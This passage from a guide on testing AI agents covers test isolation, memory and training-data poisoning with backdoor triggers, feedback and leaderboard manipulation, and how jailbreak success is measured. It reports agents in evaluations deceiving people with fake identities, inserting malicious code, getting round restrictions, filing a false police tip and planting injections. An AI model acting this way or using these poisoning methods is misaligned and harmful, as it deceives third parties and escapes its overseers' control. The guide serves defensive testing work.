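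Passwords and access keys should be dummies that work only inside the test. Some can also serve as alarms that alert the team if anyone tries to use them elsewhere, which would mean something has escaped. The network should block every connection the team hasn't specifically allowed. If the agent needs to download software, the team can provide a local copy of the packages instead of giving it internet access.

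The hostile text used in injection tests must also stay inside the test environment. If a tester puts it on a public web page to see whether the shop's agent follows it, it may hijack a stranger's agent that visits the page.

Even specialists have got this wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which the UK institute gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with 122 runs in total. It had left the internet open so that the agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

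In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. During a security test, agents also made real prompt injection attempts by planting hidden instructions for other people's AI systems to find.

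Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35. These figures don't give a reliable rate for either model, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI hadn't prohibited it either, because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need the instruction. It had also set up some runs incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. This error can't fully explain the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. The institute is still investigating whether the agents understood that their targets were real.

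It found no evidence of actual harm, but this was partly luck, because it had not been monitoring the test itself. Its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour. By then the activity had been going on for about three days.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes similar trouble at Anthropic, where Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some that belong to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the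 police called "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In both cases the agents were pursuing tasks their testers had set, with no hostile outsider involved, so a red team can't make a test safe just by choosing harmless attack text. The UK institute is now adding detailed network limits and live monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also plans to check that each task has a legitimate solution. Cutting off the internet makes a test less realistic, and an agent that can't download a common tool may look weaker than it is. These drawbacks matter little for a company testing its own refund agent, which needs only a mailbox, a database and a payment service.

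Isolation can also fail. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes (sealed test environments) had identified the organisation running it and one of the human operators, despite precautions. Gray Swan attacks its simulated environments, and has outsiders attack them, before letting contestants in. It also requires a person to supervise each agent and bars contestants who ignore a misbehaving agent.

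A small team can check its own environment in a few minutes. Before each test, someone should try to connect from inside the environment to an outside server that the team owns, and try to log in to the real service with one of the dummy passwords. If either attempt works, the test shouldn't start.

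## Data that users leave behind: memory, feedback and fine-tuning

The refund agent keeps notes on each customer, so a hostile email can affect later conversations. One person's input can also reach other people through shared documents, ratings and training data.

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had it posting racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. Some of the worst posts only repeated what users had told it to repeat, so Tay is an imperfect example of a model learning bad behaviour.

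| Route | What the attacker controls | What persists | Who suffers | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | A message, file or page that the agent reads | A false note | The user it describes, or the company | When a later task concerns the same subject |
| Shared document store | A document that many answers draw on | The altered text and any summaries of it | Anyone who asks about it | At the next matching question |
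| Ratings and conversations | Prompts and ratings | A change in the model's weights | Everyone who uses the new version | After the next training run |
| Customer fine-tuning | Some examples in a company's training file | A change in that company's version of the model | The company and its customers | After training, perhaps only when a trigger appears |

### False memories

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a document could make an assistant save an invented fact about its user. The attacker couldn't see the memory store and took no part in later conversations. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the invented facts meant to influence conversations, such as false preferences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. For invented facts meant to change how an agent acted, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%, respectively.

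A false memory has no effect until an agent retrieves it. Agents retrieved it for 90% to 98% of requests on a related subject and 3% to 18% of unrelated requests. After retrieving it for a related task, they acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A tester who plants a false note about refunds and then asks about delivery times will probably conclude, wrongly, that the attack failed.

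The software that manages the memory also matters. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems by putting one hostile instruction in a tool result, then giving the agent a series of ordinary tasks. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna with attacks tuned to each system.

| Memory system | Obeyed at once | Saved | Retrieved in later tasks | Obeyed in later tasks |
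|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 98% | 93% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 100% | 31% | 9% |
| Letta | 26% | 96% | 72% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 77% | 72% | 21% |
| Memora | 25% | 99% | 93% | 30% |

Graphiti always saved the instruction but usually didn't retrieve it, probably because it stores whole episodes and returns only short facts extracted from them. With Mem0, the agent obeyed the instruction immediately in only 10% of runs but obeyed it at least once later in 40%, so a test that stopped after the first task would have missed most of those failures.

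These agents started with empty memories, which made the attack easier. In a harder test, Yang and colleagues mixed tasks from four areas and first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. Agents then obeyed in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and the rate for Letta fell to zero. But with Memora, the agent still obeyed at least once in 45% of runs. Testers should try both an empty memory and a realistically full one.

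Companies are already trying to plant instructions in the memory of assistants that the public uses. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The count includes attempts whether or not the assistant obeyed.

### Shared document stores

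The shop's help pages are a shared document store, so the insider who rewrites the refund policy there can mislead every customer who asks about refunds.

Information can also leak from a shared store without any attacker. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that serves a research group. The agent learns one scientist's preferred methods and saves them in a common "playbook". When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals unpublished work.

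Leaks between customers often have a simpler cause: the system searches everyone's records together. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which any one of three measures could prevent such leaks: separate stores, a search filter based on ownership, or an ownership check on the results before the model receives them. The shop should use at least two. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test of a live memory service that didn't fully enforce the limits on who could read a record when someone fetched it by its identifier. The developers have fixed the gap, but a tester who tried only the search function could easily have missed it.

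### Ratings and conversations

A company that trains on users' ratings gives strangers some influence over the next version of its model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who gets a model to produce a false answer some of the time, then upvotes that answer and downvotes the correct one. The attacker can only steer the model towards the training examples, not write them.

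Poisoning 200 of 2,000 examples raised a model's preference for false statements about an invented animal from 5% to 65% on two-option questions. In another test, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its answers to open-ended requests. False facts were much harder to plant in open-ended answers, appearing in only 16% of those answers even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned. The main results come from a model with 7 billion parameters, and the feedback was simulated rather than submitted to a real service. I would therefore worry more about an attacker who makes an existing bad behavior more common than about one who teaches a large model a new false fact.

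Attackers can also manipulate the votes that companies use to compare models. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added simulated votes to a public dataset of more than 100,000 votes from LMArena, where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. Adding about 10% more votes moved some models up by as many as 20 places. Votes on pairs that didn't include the favoured model also helped, by lowering its rivals' rankings. Checking only the votes on that model would therefore miss some of the manipulation. The study examined rankings rather than training, but a company that chooses its next release by user vote has a similar weakness.

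Honest users' ratings can also mislead, so removing every malicious rater would not make feedback reliable. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found that chatbot users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The chatbot's team decided not to train directly on predicted ratings and used them only as extra scores when ranking possible replies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that Claude users gave favourable ratings to conversations that risked undermining their own judgement.

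### How few poisoned documents are enough

In at least one simple attack, a large training set does not dilute the effect of poisoned documents, although developers once had reason to hope it would. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities showed this in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to teach a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Here, a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish.

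Poisoning worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The team measured gibberish by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and all the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents ended above 200.

Producing gibberish is a narrow and fairly harmless effect. Anthropic warns that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that larger models kept less of a planted preference after fine-tuning, which is somewhat reassuring.

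### Fine-tuning on a customer's data

If the refund shop starts fine-tuning its model on old support chats, a fraudster who has written to the shop 300 times will have written part of the training data. The supplier would normally keep that model separate from other customers' models, so the damage would fall mainly on the shop and the people it serves.

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, using Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the latter through OpenAI's public service. They planted a trigger that made the models comply with harmful requests. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

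Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can even make the poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers from prompts that all included the name Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can learn behaviors from seemingly unrelated text written by a copy of itself. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists without the name, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when a prompt mentioned another name.

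The likely explanation is that the poisoned data doesn't show whether German goes with Michael or with lists of numbers. The clean lists rule out the numbers. Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple model in which the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)),

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% after adding the clean ones. They chose those values to illustrate the idea, so the close match isn't independent evidence for it.

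The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. When the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grader under a special prompt, mixing in clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary prompt stayed at about 4.5%. A supplier that tests only a customer's file could therefore approve it and still end up with a backdoored model, so suppliers should test the model trained on the final mixture.

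The training experiments by Hillel, Souly and Clarke and their colleagues used models with at most 13 billion parameters, apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. These experiments show that the attacks are possible, but not how many examples an attacker would need against GPT-6 Astra. The memory studies are more relevant to current products because they tested recent commercial models.

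### Markers, updates and rollback

The simplest test is to plant a harmless invented fact and see where it turns up. A tester could use one account to tell the refund agent that she owns a parrot called Quillon, then use another account to ask it about customers' pets. She should plant a different fact for each route, so that if one turns up she knows how it got there.

*Who Remembers What?* (2026) uses a more realistic test. It plants invented private facts in files with dull names, such as a half-finished loan application, and checks whether the agent opens the file. It then checks whether the fact reaches the text from which the system writes memories, the user's own memory store, or another user's store. Checking each step separately shows which one failed. Testers should search for the fact's meaning as well as its exact wording, because memory systems often paraphrase.

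To check separation between users, the tester tries to retrieve the first account's marker from the second account by every available method, including search, record identifiers, summaries and exports. She should repeat the test with two employees of the same business customer, since users may be less well separated within a customer's account than across accounts.

Markers in training data need more copies. If 100 poisoned documents fail where 250 succeed, the absence of a marker planted only once proves almost nothing. The team should train a private copy of the model with different numbers of marked documents to find how many it takes for the marker to appear.

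Before releasing an update, the developer should put the same questions to the old and new versions and compare many answers to each question. The questions should cover behaviour that an attacker would want to change, such as secure coding or refund decisions. General benchmarks aren't enough, because the attacks by Hillel and colleagues barely changed scores on a broad knowledge test. The comparison still can't reveal a backdoor if none of the questions contains its trigger.

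Deletion needs its own test, because information from a deleted memory can remain elsewhere in the system. In same-domain tests by Yang and colleagues, 63% of A-MEM's retrievals of the tuned attack included text that the system had written after the original infection. Deleting the first false note would have left those copies in place. *MemLeak* (2026) reports that after a system had deleted a fact and the images tagged with it, the remaining images still revealed the fact in 12% of probes.

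A good repair also has to leave other people's data intact. *MemSecBench* (2026) checks that the malicious memory is gone and the harmless ones remain. For the shop, the tester would plant a false note, make several genuine changes, such as a new delivery address, and then ask the staff to undo the attack. Restoring yesterday's backup would remove the note, but the next parcel might go to the old address.

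The dependable way to fix a poisoned model is to return to a version saved before the poisoning and retrain it without the bad data, because developers can't simply delete one example from a trained model's weights. Developers can rehearse this process to check whether they have kept that version, know which data went into each later one, and can switch customers back without breaking their software.

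### What the defences cost honest users

Provenance records, which log who supplied each piece of data and when, make all of this easier. They take little computing power, but they create another store of personal information for the company to protect and eventually delete. They should also stay out of the training text. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing tags that identify a source, because the model could learn to treat one as a trigger.

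Screening can stop many false memories, though its success varies by model. Pulipaka and colleagues used automated search to improve the instructions telling assistants not to save memories from outside documents. These instructions cut the success rate of attacks on preferences to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6.2% for Kimi K2.6. When the attacker adapted, the rate stayed at zero for Claude but rose to 64.6% for Kimi. The assistants still saved what users directly asked them to remember, so the defence takes away little usefulness and is worth having. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the generous saving and retrieval that help an agent with long tasks also give attackers more openings. Saving less in general would therefore protect users further, but it could make agents worse at long tasks.

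Limiting each user's influence makes attacks on ratings harder. If a company counts at most five ratings per account in each training run, an attacker who needs 200 must control 40 accounts. But these limits hurt people with unusual but legitimate needs. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026), which proposes a way to learn from corrupted feedback, warns that such methods can misclassify minority opinions as attacks. If 30 Welsh speakers report the same translation error, their reports may look like a coordinated campaign. A person should read clusters of similar feedback before the system discards them.

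Delaying updates gives staff time to find an attack before it reaches everyone, but it also delays corrections from honest users. Feedback about writing style can wait a month, but a product recall has to reach customers the same day. The shop can avoid most of this conflict by keeping urgent facts in a database that only staff can change. It should also keep anything that affects money there. The agent may remember that a customer prefers short replies, but it should look up whether she is entitled to a refund.

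## Judging success and measuring resistance

A tester who plants a false note in the refund agent's memory can easily check whether the attack worked, because the agent either pays the refund or doesn't. It is harder to decide whether a vague answer about a poison counts as a successful attack on a chatbot. Researchers usually leave that decision to a program and report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a chosen judge counts as successful.

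The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate normally counts the attacker's goals, such as getting one particular harmful answer, and that a study may allow many tries at each goal. Suppose a tester makes ten tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and the judge counts five replies as successful attacks, all to different requests. The success rate is 1% per try but 10% per request. A different judge, a lower cut-off on the judge's scale or an easier set of requests would change both figures even if the model stayed the same.

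### Eight judges, the same replies

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judge model.

The team then ran two attacks on two of Meta's older models, using 520 harmful requests, and scored the same replies with eight judges from the papers. One judge only looks for refusal phrases, three are classifiers, and four are prompts that ask GPT-4o for a verdict. For one attack, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge.

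All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies to that attack. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human reader counted as successes. The second attack worked on most requests, and every judge rated it far above the first. The choice of judge therefore matters most when successes are rare, as they are for well-defended products.

Two of the judges even disagreed about which model was weaker.

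| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reader | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama-3, nearly all of them fake news, fake reviews and similar misinformation. OpenAI's tool takes only the reply as input, not the request. It flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the human reader didn't count as successes, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A model that names the danger when it refuses can therefore look worse than one that refuses without naming it.

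The reversal is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Only the gap under OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the other six judges put the two models within one point of each other. The human labels came from a single person. The study shows that a judge can reverse a ranking, but it doesn't measure how often.

The cut-off also had a large effect. One judge scored replies from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as successes, and 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

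### Doing what was asked and causing harm

Some of these disagreements are mistakes, but others arise because the judges answer different questions. Wan and colleagues separate whether the model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm. When they asked Llama-3 for fake news, it wrote a story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. The model had more or less followed the instruction, but the story was too absurd for anyone to believe. Two judges flagged it for violence and two treated it as parody.

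A model can also write weapon instructions that wouldn't work. The human reader in the study counted such instructions as a successful attack, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm. That seems right to me, because a safeguard that lets through faulty weapon instructions has failed, and the next set may be correct.

Judges that look only for refusals can greatly overestimate how often an attack succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages. Its success rate was 96.0% according to a judge that searched for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

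More sophisticated judges also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did little better than chance on replies to attacks. The sample was harder to judge than a full set of replies, because people labelled only those that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. The result still matters because success rates count flagged replies.

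Attacks that try each request many times benefit most when a judge mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones. Suppose a judge makes this mistake on 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent. After 100 tries per request, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear broken on 63% of requests. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relied on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for judge errors and the lowest afterwards. They advise testers to collect several apparent successes per request instead of stopping at the first. Adding judges helps less, because on some requests nearly all the judges were wrong together.

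The refund shop can avoid much of this trouble by using a program to check whether a customer's address left the system or a payment went through. It then needs a language model only to judge conversations where the harm lies in the words themselves.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates: they must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must measure it accurately. One published comparison that fails the first condition gave a new attack a score of 89% and an established one 31%. The researchers had taken a single final reply per request from the old attack, but the best of 392 replies from the new one. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, 392 tries give

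1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁹² ≈ 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. They also turned up the randomness of a Llama 2 model's output and sent it plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply succeeded. Another study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak against the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone proposing a new attack should first show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

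The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one attack on GPT-4.1 mini started behind another and had overtaken it by the fifteenth try. Feng and colleagues offer a way to predict the success rate after many tries from a smaller test. If A(n) is the share of requests broken within n tries, then for a larger number N

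A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α,

where α depends on how much the requests vary in difficulty. A small α means that many requests are very hard to break, so extra tries add successes slowly. If 60% of requests break within 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 84% should break within 1,000. The method's predictions for 1,000 tries were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. It doesn't suit every attack, however. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) had to modify it because some requests broke on nearly every try and many never broke in 100.

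A judge can violate the second condition even if it is equally accurate on both systems. If a is the true success rate, T the share of real successes that the judge catches, and F the share of failures that it wrongly counts, the reported rate will average

T × a + F × (1 − a).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each of two systems actually succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. But the judge is stricter with the first system, where it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The reported success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, which makes the second system look less safe.

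Test prompts may also fail to measure what they are meant to. One set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. The high success rate reported for that category was therefore poor evidence of danger.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* tries to make comparisons fairer by using the same judge to score each model with and without attacks. The average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack. Measuring the drop removes some of the judge's errors, but not those that attacks cause by making replies harder to read. A small drop can also make a model look safer than it is if it was unsafe to begin with.

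### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, tests every model with the same attacks, requests and judges, and reports resistance in dollars. Timm and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 of the more than 100 million valid combinations of 67 components from known jailbreaks. One experienced red-teamer put together the 500 expert combinations.

They also prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half are openly malicious. Testing every combination with every request on four models would have required more than two million tests, so the team screened the combinations in three stages.

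| Stage | Requests per area | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54, or 75% |

A combination that passed the third stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and area. The first stage discards few good candidates, because a combination that succeeds on 75% of requests has about a 3% chance of scoring below four out of eight.

Three automated judges scored each reply from 0 to 1. One rated how far the reply complied, one whether it addressed the request, and one how much of a list of expected harmful details it contained. To count as a successful attack, a reply had to reach 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the third. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand. Compared with those labels, the judges passed 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones.

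The final step was to divide the money spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found for it. The random search found 63 for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 |
| Cost of finding and confirming one for cyber, with screening | $206 | $581 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 |
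| The same without screening | $954 | $6,200 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 |

The last two rows answer a more practical question, because a criminal needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure that it works. Timm and colleagues estimate this cost roughly as

price per try × combinations tried before one works × tries per combination.

They assume that the attacker tests each combination on eight requests, then confirms the promising combinations on 103. They also adjust for near-duplicates, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same trick by chance than one of ten separate tricks.

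"The cost of jailbreaking Grok" can mean very different things. For cyber, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average of $24 per jailbreak found, while finding and confirming one costs $206 with screening and $954 without. These figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they exclude wages. They are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The ranking stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions.

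The figure of over $14,000 depends on the size of the test. If a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker using this method would probably have to spend at least that much. The same limit applies to biology on all four models, because random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of them. The test therefore can't show whether Claude's biology safeguards are stronger than Grok's.

The judges' errors probably make the counts too low. If they miss 23.6% of successes, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average. They may miss fewer when a jailbreak works well, since clear successes are easier to recognise. The error rates are also slightly too low, because reviewers took a second look only at cases where the judges and the human labels disagreed, which could only improve the agreement. Before that review, the judges appeared to miss 28.5% of successes.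 People labelled replies from only one of the four models in the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Timm and colleagues tested the models through their APIs, so the results may not hold for the companies' own apps. The attacks also didn't adapt to the target. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says explicitly that this is not the hardest possible test. The leaderboard contains no harmless requests, whereas the index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

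### What it means to find nothing

None of the 1,000 random combinations was universal against Claude Fable 5. If a share p of all possible combinations were universal, the chance that 1,000 random draws would miss them all is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

If a test tries 1,000 of 100 million possible combinations at random and finds no universal jailbreaks, the upper bound on their share is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. With any larger share, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one. Dividing three by the number of tries gives almost the same bound. Since 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, the true number of universal jailbreaks may be zero, but a sample of 1,000 can't establish that.

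The same calculation applies to repeated tries at one request. If 1,000 independent tries all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3% per try. At that rate, an attacker who also makes 1,000 tries would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A test with no successes therefore can't rule out success by an equally persistent attacker.

| Tries in the test, all failures | Upper bound per try | Chance of success for an attacker with 1,000 tries, at that bound |
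|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

To keep that attacker's chance below 1%, a tester would need about 300,000 failures and no successes. Few teams could do that by hand.

Some software estimates the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the results. This common method hides this uncertainty when there are no successes, because it gives a range from zero to zero. In one such case, *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that the exact upper bound was 3.6%. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead uses the Wilson interval, which remains valid when a rate is close to zero. For 1,000 failed attempts, it gives an upper limit of 0.38%, which is slightly higher than a one-sided limit because it also allows for error in the other direction.

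Even leading products do not block every attack. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards on chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon.

Real attempts are not independent, and some requests are harder than others. A thousand prompts that reword ten ideas may provide only as much evidence as ten independent attempts. If all ten fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%. An average success rate of 0.3% could mean that every request succeeds occasionally, or that one request in 333 succeeds every time.

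Testing each request only once can also hide a weakness. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 once each, none of their judges recorded a success. When they sampled 100 replies to each request, the judge model that checked for specific and convincing answers recorded a success for half of the requests. That figure may be too high, because some of the replies were incoherent and judge errors have more effect when choosing among so many replies. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) proposes a more informative test, which fixes different openings for a reply, samples many continuations of each, and estimates how risky each opening is. Zhou and Wang found risky continuations close to replies that looked safe, which a yes-or-no score would have missed.

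Adaptive attackers violate the independence assumption more seriously because they learn from failure. Their 900th attempt may be far more likely to succeed than their first, so no single success rate describes the attack. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, therefore counts an entire adaptive attack as one trial with a fixed budget. If 20 testers each make 50 attempts and learn from them, the test contains 20 trials, not 1,000, and effectively fewer if the testers share ideas. Even if all 20 work independently and fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 14% per attacker, and it applies only to attackers with similar skill, time and tools.

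### Effort, detection and useful answers

A success rate also leaves out how hard the attacker had to work. The time experts take, such as the ten minutes and seven hours recorded by the UK institute, measures this for human attackers but depends on who the experts are. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead measure the computation an attack uses. They point out that if a test allows ten tries, the success rate is 100% whether attacks succeed on the first try or the tenth.

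Their measure is the average computation per request that an attack needs to succeed on half of the requests. They tested ten small open-weight models with three attacks. The table shows this computation, in trillions of arithmetic operations, for two of the attacks on the smallest and largest versions of one model, Qwen2.5.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
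| Search using the model's internal calculations | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

The larger model took much more resources to break by search, but an attacker would use the templates instead, which still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten tries. Extra safety training on another model slightly increased the resources the template attack needed, but it also let the search attack reach 50% success, a rate that attack had never reached against the original model. The resources needed to break the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between types of harm.

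These amounts of computing are tiny. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second would finish 22.8 trillion in about a quarter of a second. The measure is therefore better for comparing attacks than for deciding whether the computing required would deter anyone. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks or leading commercial models, so their figures can't be applied to GPT-6 Astra.

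Time to detection runs from an attacker's first hostile request until a person or automated system intervenes, and it shows how well the monitoring around a model works. FAR.AI describes an attacker's search as a race to find a vulnerable model before giving up or getting caught, but its cost estimates leave out the risk of getting caught. A service whose jailbreak takes seven hours to find may be safer than an unmonitored service whose jailbreak takes ten, if the first reliably blocks attackers after two hours and they can't resume their progress from a new account. Testers can measure time to detection by leaving detection switched on and recording when the first alert arrives, when someone acts on it, and what the attacker has obtained by then.

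The usefulness of the answer also matters, because a jailbreak can make a model less capable, as Anthropic's tests on Claude Opus 4 showed. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers they obtained were accurate. They cite recent research suggesting that the loss of capability disappears as models improve, so developers shouldn't rely on it as a safeguard. Testers can measure the loss with difficult but harmless questions, as Anthropic did, without having to find out whether a weapon recipe works.

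For the refund shop, the most useful measure is the money lost before someone stops the attack. A fraud ring that files 20 false £90 claims an hour and succeeds with half of them costs the shop £900 an hour. If the shop takes six hours to notice, it loses £5,400. Halving the success rate would save £2,700, and so would noticing in three hours.

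## Severity, repair and disclosure after a bypass is found

Suppose a customer tells the refund shop that its agent emailed her a stranger's address. The shop has to stop the leak, find out whether it has happened before, and repair the agent while keeping it useful to everyone else. A developer takes similar steps when a researcher reports a jailbreak, but the developer's repair is usually less complete.

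### From report to repair

| Step | The agent reveals an address | A chatbot has a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce it | Resend the emails to a test copy | Repeat the prompts on the same version with the same filters |
| Judge severity | Check whether it reveals anyone's address or only some | Check what help it gives and on how many requests |
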